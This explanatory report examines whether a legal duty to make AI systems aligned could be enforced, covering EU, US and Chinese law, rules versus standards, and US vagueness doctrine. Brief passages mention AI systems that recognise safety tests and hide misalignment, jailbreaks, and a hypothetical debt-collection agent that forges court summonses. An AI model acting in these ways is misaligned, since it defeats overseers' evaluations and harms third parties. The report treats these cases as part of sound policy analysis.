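# Whether a legal duty to make AI systems aligned could be enforced

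## What a duty to align AI would require and how legal duties are enforced

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend or acts by values they accept. Misalignment varies in degree, from a chatbot that flatters a user who asked for honest criticism to an automated agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Developers now work on alignment mostly because they want to or because customers dislike misaligned systems. A legal duty would oblige them to align their systems. If a developer's model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) fell short, a public authority could order the developer to repair it, withdraw it or pay a penalty. Winning such a case would depend on what courts accept as clear and as proven, at least as much as on computer science.

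In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that most earlier writers pictured law as an umpire that calls a foul when an AI system is inadequately aligned. Boeglin prefers to see law as a coach, a source of solutions for AI systems to copy. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish designing AI systems that follow legal rules and methods from regulating the people and companies that build and use the systems. A duty to align AI belongs to the second project, in which law acts as an umpire.

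Kolt and colleagues also divide alignment into the normative problem of which values a system should follow and the technical problem of how to make the system follow them. A legislature can settle the normative problem by a vote, at least for legal purposes, but the technical problem would remain.

A user's intent can conflict with widely held values. Suppose the owner of a car with failing brakes asks a chatbot to write an advertisement calling the car roadworthy. If the chatbot complies, it does what the user intends, but a stranger may die as a result. Most people would want it to refuse, which would follow a value nearly everyone accepts but defeat the user's intent. A law requiring alignment has to address both intent and values.

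This report uses an invented example of a duty that a legislature might enact: "A developer shall ensure that its AI model is aligned with human intent and human values." The example is useful because it is roughly what people have in mind when they propose that the law should require alignment, and because it is short enough that its gaps are easy to see.

### What the example duty leaves open

The clause does not specify whose intent counts, which could be that of the user who types the request, the company that builds a product on the model, the developer that trained it, or the public. If "human intent" means the user's, the developer is in breach in the car advertisement example whatever the model does, because the clause requires both intent and values to be satisfied and the model can satisfy only one. If it means the developer's, the conflict disappears, but the developer then writes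 its own legal test. That is close to present practice. Kolt and colleagues report that most alignment techniques train systems to comply with policies written by companies or to satisfy the preferences that individual users reveal.

"Human values" is broader still, because people hold different and sometimes contradictory values. Few would defend the seller of the car, but people disagree about assisted dying and blasphemy. A court could limit the phrase to values that have legal force, such as the rights in a constitution. Or it could defer to the developer's published principles, though Kolt and colleagues object that companies often choose these opaquely and with too little public input or scrutiny. The same model could meet the duty under one reading and breach it under the other.

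The law would also have to set how much deviation it tolerates. Suppose a model answers a hundred million requests a day and goes wrong in one out of every million. It would misbehave a hundred times a day, yet few engineers would call it badly built. Real systems have many known faults. Kolt and colleagues list untruthful content, biased outputs, flattery, leaks of private information and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. If any deviation counts as a breach, every developer breaks the law on the day it takes effect, and the regulator's real power is choosing whom to pursue. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much deviation is acceptable and how to weigh many minor failures, such as a hundred rude replies, against one serious failure, such as an act of sabotage.

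It also matters whether a developer must meet the duty when training ends, when it releases the model, or whenever the model is used afterwards. Models change over that time as developers retrain them, customers adapt them for special purposes, and outsiders remove safeguards. If a case reaches court two years after the release of an aligned model, the model may exist in a dozen versions, some of which its developer has never seen.

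The last gap is in the verb "shall ensure", which could create either of two kinds of duty. A person breaches a duty of result whenever the required outcome is missing, regardless of effort, but breaches a duty of conduct only by failing to take certain steps or a certain degree of care. The American Society of International Law (ASIL 2025) describes the same distinction for states, which must achieve a specific result under the first kind of duty and do their best to achieve it under the second. "Shall ensure" sounds like a duty of result. If it is one, a developer that did everything science allows still breaks the law when its model turns out to be misaligned.

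But "ensure" does not always carry that meaning. The best-known authority concerns seabed mining. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states a "responsibility to ensure" that the mining contractors they sponsor obey the Convention's rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a sponsoring state must use adequate means and do its utmost, but need not achieve the contractor's compliance in every case, so the duty is one of conduct. The judges reasoned that holding a state liable for every violation by persons under its jurisdiction would be unreasonable, but that holding it responsible for none would be equally unsatisfactory. They also noted that the verbs in the French and Spanish texts of the treaty, *veiller à* and *velar*, suggest watchfulness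 more plainly than "ensure" does.

It is debatable how far this reasoning applies to AI. A developer resembles the sponsoring state in that it answers for behaviour that it shapes without dictating each act. But the contractor is an independent person with its own legal duties, whereas the developer makes and sells the model. A court could well think that a manufacturer should answer for its product. The treaty also exempts a state from liability for damage if it has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures, and the example duty has no such exemption. The opinion therefore shows that a duty to "ensure" can require only effort, but a national court would be free to decide that the example duty requires success.

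If the duty were read as one of conduct, developers would not face an impossible demand, but they would be uncertain how much effort is enough. The ITLOS chamber conceded that the content of such a duty is hard to describe precisely. Measures that are diligent at one time may no longer be diligent once scientific or technical knowledge advances, and riskier activities call for stricter diligence. AI methods become outdated within months, so a developer could not safely rely on last year's precautions.

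### From the legal text to a penalty

When a camera records a driver passing a 50 km/h sign at 80 and the driver is fined, enforcement depends on five stages. The law binds a particular person, the sign gave that person notice, the limit can be applied to the facts without argument, the camera proves the breach, and a court will uphold the fine if the driver contests it. A regulator enforcing the example duty would have to get through the same five stages, and failure at any one of them would end the case.

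The duty must bind a person or company rather than the model, because AI systems, as Kolt and colleagues note, do not at present count as legal actors in the way corporations do. The example duty names "a developer", which works well when one company trains a model and runs it on its own computers. If a company instead publishes its model for anyone to download and a second firm retrains it, both have developed something, and each will blame the other. A more basic difficulty is that a regulator may win a case against a foreign developer but collect nothing because the developer has no office or assets in the country.

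The next requirement is notice, which means that people must be able to find the law before they act and work out from it what they may not do. Publishing the example duty in an official gazette would let people find it. Making clear what it forbids would be harder, given the gaps described above. Courts in both the United States and Europe have doctrines for refusing to enforce a law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits.

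The regulator then has to apply the text to facts. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, from a legal standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content a court or regulator settles when applying it. Legal standards can be enforced despite their open wording. Courts can apply the duty of reasonable care every day because generations of decided cases, and a shared sense of how a sensible driver behaves, have clarified what it requires. The example duty is also a legal standard, but courts have no such history of applying "aligned", and a judge could not easily imagine what a sensible developer would do.

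A drafter can supply the missing content by replacing the word with a list of tests or procedures, which makes the remaining stages easier. But this also changes what the law requires, because a developer could pass every test with a model that is misaligned in some way the tests do not catch. Much of the difficulty of an alignment duty is that the closer its text stays to alignment itself, the harder it is to apply.

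Fourth, someone has to prove the breach. The burden of proof normally lies with the authority that alleges a breach, which loses if it cannot prove a disputed point, although a legislature can shift some of the burden to the defendant. Under a duty of result, the authority must show that the model was misaligned; under a duty of conduct, it must show that the developer's precautions fell short. Misalignment is hard to prove because no instrument measures alignment the way a speed camera measures speed. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised that they were undergoing a safety test and sometimes concealed their misalignment. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than a clean camera reading, and a developer that had to prove its model aligned would face the same problem. Precautions leave written records, but most of these are in the developer's own files,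 so a regulator also needs the power to demand them.

The kind of penalty affects how strong the proof must be. A civil penalty is usually a sum of money that a regulator or civil court imposes without convicting anyone of a crime. In common-law countries, the authority generally has to show only that a breach is more likely than not. A criminal penalty follows a conviction and can include prison. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and courts tend to require clearer wording from the legislature. Expert testimony that a model was "probably misaligned" might be enough to win a civil case, but it would not be enough for a conviction.

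Finally, the regulator needs a decision that survives an appeal. A court may check whether the regulator had the power to act, read the law correctly, had enough evidence and chose a proportionate sanction. A fine is simpler than an order to change behaviour, which must tell the developer what to do. An order to "align your model" would only repeat the disputed clause. The regulator would do better to order something a judge can verify, such as withdrawing a version from sale or switching off a function.

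### Where the law stands

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains the phrase closest to the example duty. Recital 110, on the "systemic risks" of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task), lists risks that international approaches have identified as needing attention. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. The phrase refers only to intent, and the recital mentions values later, as something that disinformation and breaches of privacy may threaten. The recital also states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle.

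Recital 110 does not oblige a developer to do anything. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which the legislators explain their reasons. The European Court of Justice addressed their status in *Nilsson & Ors* (Case C-162/97, 1998). According to the case summary, the preamble to a Community act "has no binding legal force", and nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions. A regulator that fined a developer for breaching recital 110 would lose at the first stage because the recital imposes no binding duty.

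Courts consult recitals when an article is unclear, so the recital still has a use. The Act's articles oblige providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and recital 110 supports the argument that loss of control through misalignment is one of them. On that reading, a provider that never looked for misalignment could be in breach, but one that looked hard and took sensible measures would have a good defence even if its model was still misaligned. The voluntary code that accompanies these articles, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes further in its wording, listing misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate sources of risk. The European Union treated general ethical values as it did alignment, putting seven principles for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, fairness and accountability,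 in another recital that describes them as "non-binding".

Other enacted laws address alignment without requiring developers to achieve it. As Kolt and colleagues point out, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act refer to the risk that a model engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This is a fair description of severe misalignment in terms a criminal court would recognise. Legislators used it to identify risks for developers to manage, but did not add a general duty to build aligned models. In the United States defence act for 2026, Congress set up a committee on the future of AI, whose mandate includes analysing AI risks. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the section applies primarily to the government rather than the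 private sector.

China has gone furthest towards a binding duty about values. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require those who provide or use such services to uphold "core socialist values", though the clause does not use the word "aligned". Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) that ten government departments took a procedural approach in April 2026, issuing a trial guideline under which ethics reviews should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy.

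Very little law requires alignment by name, so there is no body of judgments for predicting how well the example duty could be enforced. The closest evidence comes from other broadly worded duties, such as those to keep workplaces safe or personal data secure. For decades, regulators have had to define what these duties require, prove breaches and defend their conclusions in court.

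## Choosing the words: rules, legal standards and the target of alignment

To enact the example duty in a usable form, a legislature would have to decide how much of the duty's content to fix in advance and what a model should be aligned with. Lawyers and economists were arguing about the precision of laws long before AI.

### The price of a precise law

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference between a rule and a legal standard as a matter of when somebody works out what the law requires in a given situation. A legislature or regulator does this once for a rule, before anyone acts. Under a legal standard, everyone who wants to comply has to do it themselves, and a court does it again if there is a dispute. Rules therefore usually take more work to create, while legal standards take more work to follow and to judge. A rule is worth writing when the same conduct recurs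 often, because it saves a great deal of work later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule on testing AI models costs $5 million to write, because the regulator must commission research, while a legal standard costs $200,000. Each developer spends $20,000 a year finding out what the rule requires, or $150,000 finding out what the legal standard requires. One developer in ten goes to court each year. A case costs $100,000 under the rule and $500,000 under the legal standard, since experts have to argue about how much care was enough. These yearly costs average $30,000 per developer under the rule and $200,000 under the legal standard.

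| Total cost in the first year | Rule | Legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers | $5.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Ten thousand developers | $305 million | about $2 billion |

The rule costs an extra $4.8 million to write and saves $170,000 per developer, so it breaks even at about 28 developers. But the number of developers is only a rough guide to how often the same question comes up. If each of the ten developers releases a new version every month and has to answer the question again each time, the rule already saves money. But AI methods change quickly, and if the regulator has to rewrite the rule every three months at full cost, the break-even point rises to 117 developers.

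Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small developer that cannot afford $150,000 for legal advice will guess. He also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A 300-page test protocol and a ban on models above a certain size are both rules, though the protocol is far more detailed. When a crude rule catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones, part of the problem may be its lack of detail, which more drafting could fix at added expense.

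Regulators often do not know what compliance would cost. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* examines this problem. Under a rule, firms know the required level of care from the start. Under a legal standard, they act first, and the regulator infers their costs from what they did and sets a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust, so legal standards are relatively more attractive when adjustment is cheap. The cost of adjustment varies greatly for AI developers. Adding a filter to a released model costs little, but a developer that learns it should have used different training data may have to train the model again.

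Open wording may also help a regulator with a small staff, because firms find its inaction harder to interpret. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) point out in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that enforcement is expensive and states sometimes skip it. When a state ignores breaches of a rule, firms can be fairly sure that it lacks the capacity to enforce, and they can break the law with some impunity. Under a legal standard, they cannot tell whether the state is weak or simply thinks they have complied, so some may go on complying. An alignment duty would probably start out under a thinly staffed regulator and might benefit from this uncertainty until a developer defied the regulator and showed that it could not enforce the duty.

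### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Only a handful of companies build these systems, which on Kaplow's reasoning already favours legal standards. The paper uses "principle" for a very open legal standard, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". It places principles and rules at opposite ends of a spectrum, and a single law can put different requirements at different points along it.

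The first step in their framework is to set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. That limit depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far firms' own incentives already serve the law's purpose. The second step is to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a technical standards body should supply the detail. This depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how burdensome that is, whose incentives fit the law's purpose, and whether the body that delegates the drafting can supervise the result.

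Judged by the questions about specificity, the example duty is a poor candidate for a detailed rule. Experts disagree about the risk, and nobody knows a procedure that reliably produces an aligned model, so such a rule could easily prescribe the wrong thing.

Schuett and colleagues tried the framework on nine safety practices from a list that the UK government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. They stress that the exact positions are uncertain.

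| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie safety measures to dangerous capabilities | Rather abstract | Companies, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Rather abstract | Companies, which know best how to draw out their own models' abilities |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators, who collect information routinely |
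| Security, including protection of a model's files from theft | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and companies for the rest |
| Labels and watermarks for AI-generated material | Rather specific where older standards exist | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
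| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Government institutes for the topics, researchers for the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies, which should set objectives but not techniques |
| Checking training data | Quite abstract | Mostly companies, since outsiders may not see the data |

Five of the nine practices are near the abstract end. Those that can already be worded precisely involve routine reporting or borrow from older fields such as software security. Alignment itself appears mainly as a subject developers might have to research, which suggests that regulators were far from being able to specify it.

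The paper recommends starting with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while regulators closely monitor how developers comply. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, and independent auditors would check whether companies follow their own policies. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their expertise. As good practice emerged, the requirements would probably become more like rules.

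This advice rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if some of them are wrong. They assume, for instance, that the risks are poorly understood, that companies are best placed to invent safety measures, and that companies can cope with legal uncertainty. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but concede that this could undermine either approach, since such developers might interpret a principle too generously or look for loopholes in a rule. The most doubtful assumption for an alignment duty is that regulators can judge a developer's precautions more easily than they can write detailed rules. A building inspector can often tell that a beam is strong enough without being able to design the building, but an AI inspector has no equally reliable way to tell whether alignment training has worked.

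Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, found them burdensome and unable to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s onwards relied more on principles. But those regulators started out with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators began with much less expertise than the companies they oversee.

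The EU's AI Act, passed before the paper appeared, takes a similar approach. Its articles state broad duties on systemic risk and leave much of the detail to a voluntary code. In the United States, Schuett and colleagues expected precise reporting requirements under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some states then passed their own laws. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that from January 2027 New York will require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that California already requires incident reports within 15 days. Both states require developers to publish safety frameworks but let them write the frameworks themselves. This is close to the split in the table, with precise rules for reporting and open wording for managing risk. Colorado has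 replaced the duty of care in its 2024 AI law.

### Meeting a rule and missing its purpose

Schuett and colleagues illustrate the weakness of precise rules with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a developer can defeat the purpose of a rule without intending to cheat.

Suppose a rule lists 1,000 dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent, and requires every model to refuse at least 990 of them. Developer A trains its model on the published list. The model refuses 998 of the listed requests, but only 600 when they are reworded. Developer B trains its model to recognise what a request is for. That model refuses 985 of the listed requests and 980 of the reworded ones. Since real users write requests in their own words, A's model will give dangerous help about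 400 times per thousand dangerous requests, and B's about 20 times. Yet only A has complied with the law. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also comply, with a perfect score.

The regulator could keep the list secret so that developers cannot train on it. But then developers cannot know in advance what the law requires, and the rule loses much of the certainty that justified the expense of writing it. Replacing the list every few months would mean paying to draft a new one each time. The legislature could also forbid "training for the test", but a court would then have to decide what that means, so the law would again rely on a legal standard.

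### Four possible targets

Even a precisely worded law has to specify what a model should be aligned with. The narrowest target is the user's intent. The user's instructions are evidence of that intent, but they leave a lot out. Boeglin imagines a user who asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027. The best available room costs $1,000 because the Indianapolis 500 motor race is that day, and an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. The right booking depends on whether the user is going to the race, which the user hasn't said.

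A more worrying problem is that some users want bad things. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system perfectly aligned with its user's intent would break the law whenever this served a user who wanted a "henchman". A statute that required only alignment with the user's intent would oblige developers to build systems that help fraudsters.

A duty to respect human values would rule that out, but nobody has the authority to declare what human values are. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers when users asked for soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw a white couple though it would draw couples of other races. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that many people concluded AI products reflected the liberal politics of the companies' employees. A judge deciding whether Gemini was aligned with human values would have had no agreed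 text to consult.

The developer's own published specification would at least provide a written standard. It might have helped in the Gemini affair, because Google said it had wanted the model to show a range of people and had not intended these results. But a developer that faced fines for departing from its specification would have a strong incentive to keep it short and vague. Legal force would also strengthen the objection that companies write these documents with too little outside scrutiny.

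### Aligning AI with the law

The remaining candidate is the law itself. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents, defined as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, should serve their users only within the limits of the law. At least in high-stakes settings such as government, the agents would have to obey a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars tended to imagine programmers translating a few legal rules into code, and doubted that computers could cope with open-ended legal language. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, and that future agents could track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

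This target works fairly well in the case of the seller whose car has failing brakes. The law overrides the seller's intent, and a court can explain why without a theory of human values. Kolt and colleagues give the similar example of a system that avoids fraudulent claims when it markets a product, whether or not fraud law applies to the system itself.

Boeglin argues that the law already has answers to most of what makes alignment difficult, and uses the hotel booking to illustrate them. Legal ideas about authority would discourage ChatGPT from booking without permission. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would direct it to serve the user, so it would not pick a worse room because OpenAI earned a higher commission. Implied contract terms and ordinary commercial practice would help it interpret a vague instruction. It could not get a discount by blackmailing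 the hotelier, even if the user would not mind. The point about agency is especially useful for the example duty, which does not specify whose intent counts.

Kolt and colleagues list several choices a drafter would still face: the jurisdiction, the areas of law that count, the method of interpretation and the level of assurance that the system will comply. More than one jurisdiction could be involved if, for example, a model ran on servers in Ireland for a user in Texas and harmed somebody in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues also warn that legal concepts built around human minds, such as criminal intent, may not suit AI systems. Fraud usually requires an intention to deceive, and it is unclear how a prosecutor would show that a model had one. California and New York refer to conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a human committed it, but this does not entirely avoid the difficulty,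 since whether a human has committed a crime often depends on intent.

Critics can also object that the law is ambiguous, fails to address much that matters, and is sometimes unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that lawyers disagree a lot, but think legal arguments are still much easier to assess than ethical ones. People broadly agree on which sources of law are authoritative, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean, whereas ethics has no such procedure. This is a good reply for a trial, but it is less helpful to a developer, who needs an answer while training the model and may have to wait years for a court's ruling. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use lawyers' methods for unclear cases, such as reasoning by analogy from earlier decisions, which might reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

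A harder problem is that the law permits some misaligned behavior. Flattery is usually legal, and so is a lot of bad advice. Kolt and colleagues describe alignment with the law as a "lower bound", to be combined with other methods, and O'Keefe and colleagues also say it won't always be enough. A statute that required only alignment with the law would be easier to enforce partly because it would demand less. A developer could comply fully and still sell a model that most people would call misaligned.

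O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but argue that in a republic it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because new laws need wide support among elected representatives and courts can check them against the constitution. They acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal and that the law can sometimes compel immoral ones. They also expect law-following systems to break the law occasionally, because perfect enforcement would be undesirable, so a statute would have to allow for some breaches. The argument is much weaker outside democracies, because a system that follows the law in a dictatorship will help to carry out whatever the dictator decrees. Kolt and colleagues base their case on rules that come from legitimate institutions, but a dictator's courts would be unlikely to accept a developer's defence that a rule was illegitimate.

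Despite these problems, the law is the easiest of the four targets for a court to use. Judges already know how to find and interpret it, and would not first have to decide what alignment means.

### Three ways to redraft the duty

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that chases unpaid invoices for small businesses, and the agent starts sending debtors forged court summonses. Neither the developer nor its customers wanted this. The outcome of a legal case would depend heavily on how the legislature had redrafted the example duty.

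It might have chosen a rule: "Before releasing an AI model, a developer shall run the tests in the Annex, and shall not release a model that takes a prohibited action in more than one run in 10,000." The developer would know exactly what it had to do, and the regulator could prove a breach from the test results. But if none of the tests involved debt collection, a developer whose model passed them would have complied despite the forged summonses. The regulator would also have to keep revising the Annex as models changed.

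A legal standard could combine reasonable care with the law as a target: "A developer shall take reasonable care to ensure that its AI model follows its users' instructions within the limits of the law." Under this standard, the forged summonses clearly matter, even though no official foresaw them. But they show only that the model misbehaved. The regulator must still prove that a careful developer would have prevented it, and the court would have few decided cases to guide it. One sample clause in *Law-Following AI* removes the need for that proof by making anyone who deploys an agent that is not law-following strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of the care they took. But this imposes a duty of result, which even the most careful company may be unable to meet.

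The third version is a duty to manage risk: "A developer shall assess how its AI model could cause serious harm by acting against its users' instructions or the law, take adequate measures to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and keep a record of both." The regulator would first ask for the record. If the developer never considered that an agent under pressure to collect money might resort to forgery, or considered it and did nothing, the regulator would have strong evidence of a breach without measuring the model's alignment. It could act before any debtor received a summons. However, a developer could keep excellent records and still release a misaligned model. "Adequate" and "acceptable" are also about as open to interpretation as "reasonable", so the parties would argue about those words instead.

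The choice of clause also affects when a regulator can step in. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the event would be enough for the most dangerous uses, because an agent's unlawful behaviour may be hard to detect and its causes hard to prove, a company may be unable to pay, and legal immunities often protect governments. They would rather prevent such agents from being deployed. The rule and the duty to manage risk suit this approach because an official can ask for test results or a risk assessment before release, whereas courts usually judge reasonable care after something has gone wrong.

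## Vagueness challenges in United States courts

A developer accused under any of these clauses could challenge the wording before a court heard any evidence about its model. In the United States, it would rely on the Constitution's due process clauses, which forbid the government to take away liberty or property without fair legal process. Courts have derived the vagueness doctrine from these clauses. Under that doctrine, a law is void if people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. A developer can raise vagueness as a defence after a regulator sues, or it can sue first and ask for an injunction, a court order that stops officials from enforcing the law. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued first and sought injunctions against AI laws in California and Colorado. Neither case has produced a final ruling on vagueness, so older cases about matters such as wages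 and grocery prices are still the best guide to whether the example duty would survive a challenge.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Oklahoma once required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A contractor who paid less risked a fine or up to six months in prison, and each day of underpayment counted as a separate offence. The General Construction Company, which was building bridges near the town of Cleveland, paid some labourers $3.20 a day. The labour commissioner told the company that the current rate was $3.60, although the commissioner's survey of local employers had found wages from $3.00 to $4.05.

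In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law requiring payment of the "current rate" of wages in the "locality" was too vague to carry criminal penalties, because people of ordinary intelligence would have to "guess at its meaning" and would disagree about how to apply it. The "current rate" was a range of wages, and nothing showed whether the legislature meant the bottom, the top or the average. "Locality" had no set boundary either, and the Court remarked that two people walking away from a bridge would be unlikely to agree on where they had left its locality.

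*Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a case about noisy protests near a school, separated two objections to vague laws. The first is that they fail to give fair notice, which was the Court's concern in *Connally*. The second is that they leave policy to be made case by case by police, judges and juries, who can use an unclear law against people they dislike. The Court upheld the noise ordinance, but judges have since used the two objections as tests for vagueness. The example duty is vulnerable to the second objection because it lets the regulator choose which of a model's many faults to pursue.

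### When an open word survives

Many laws with open wording pass these tests. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, makes it a crime to restrain trade, and the Supreme Court had read this as covering only undue restraints. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), defendants from the turpentine business objected that nobody could know in advance what a jury would find undue. The Court rejected the objection, and Justice Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on judging a matter of degree the same way a jury later will. *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) involved a wartime law that punished any "unjust or unreasonable" charge for necessities. A grocer accused of overcharging for sugar won because the law's words did not forbid any specific act.

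By itself, the word "undue" is no clearer than "unreasonable". The judges in *Connally* tried to explain the difference, though they admitted that it was sometimes hard to state. A statute is usually clear enough if its words have a technical meaning known to the people it covers, or a settled meaning in the common law, which judges have built up case by case. Courts had ruled on restraints of trade long before the Sherman Act, so a merchant's lawyer could look up the rulings, while the grocer's lawyer had no comparable record of decisions about the right price for sugar.

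"Reasonable care", which has a long line of negligence cases behind it, is therefore much safer in a statute than "aligned". A closer comparison for "aligned" is a law that the *Connally* judges discussed, which required streetcar companies in Washington, D.C. to run enough cars to carry passengers "without crowding". A court refused to enforce it because it set no threshold and juries could disagree about whether a car was crowded, even though everybody knows roughly what a crowded streetcar is. Most people could likewise recognise an extreme case of misalignment, but the example duty does not specify how much misbehaviour is too much.

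### The sliding scale

How much clarity a court demands depends on the kind of law. The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Violators could be fined $10 to $500 for each day of violation. A shop called Flipside sued and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982).

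The Court repeated the two tests from *Grayned* but warned against applying them mechanically. Courts apply a looser test to economic regulation, since businesses have good reason to read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. The village had a procedure for requesting an interpretation, which Flipside did not use. Courts also tolerate more vagueness if the law punishes only people who know what they are doing, or if the penalty is civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. They demand more precision if a law could inhibit speech, because people who are unsure of the limit steer "far wider of the unlawful zone" and say less than the law allows.

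Knowledge requirements have helped some very broadly worded laws survive vagueness challenges. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an espionage law that protected information about the "national defense", partly because prosecutors had to prove knowledge and bad faith. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Court struck down a loitering ban, noting that it was a criminal law without any such requirement and that it did more than regulate business. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* compares the sliding scale to other areas of constitutional law in which judges first put a law in a category and then choose a strict or lenient test. Much of the argument in an AI case would therefore be about which category the law belongs in.

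Flipside had also brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike a law down for everybody rather than only on the facts of one case. Under *Hoffman Estates*, such a challenge to a law that does not affect constitutional rights succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. The ordinance plainly covered the "roach clips" Flipside sold, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, so the facial challenge failed. The Court distinguished a law that sets an imprecise but understandable standard from one in which "no standard of conduct is specified at all".

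*Johnson v. United States* (2015) made facial challenges somewhat easier. The case concerned a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate how risky it was, whatever the defendant had actually done. The Supreme Court struck the provision down and rejected the idea that one clear application is enough to save a law, but it did not doubt the many laws that apply a word like "substantial" to real events. Alignment is a general property of a model, so a regulator might ask a judge to assess how a model would typically behave. That would come close to the exercise the Court rejected in *Johnson*, and the regulator would do better to base its case on something the model did.

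A regulator can also fail to give fair notice by changing its policy and applying the change to earlier conduct. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Federal Communications Commission had found two networks' broadcasts indecent because of brief swearing or nudity. The Supreme Court set the findings aside because the Commission had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. The Court did not decide whether the policy itself was too vague. An AI regulator would face the same limit if it announced a new reading of "aligned" and applied it to models already on the market.

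### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) came closest of any American law to a general duty about how AI systems behave. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job or a loan. This was a duty of conduct, like the reasonable-care version of the example duty, but it covered only discrimination, not alignment in general.

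xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) put the penalty at $20,000 per violation and made six constitutional claims, of which vagueness was the fifth. It gave "reasonable care" only a short paragraph, objecting that the law did not define the phrase. The negligence cases make that objection weak.

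xAI had better material in the definition of discrimination. The law covered treatment based on "perceived" characteristics, and xAI asked whose perception counted. The law also exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants in order to "redress historical discrimination". xAI asked how far back that history went, and whether it included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. It added a complaint about arbitrary enforcement: the attorney general would write the detailed rules and was also the only person who could enforce them.

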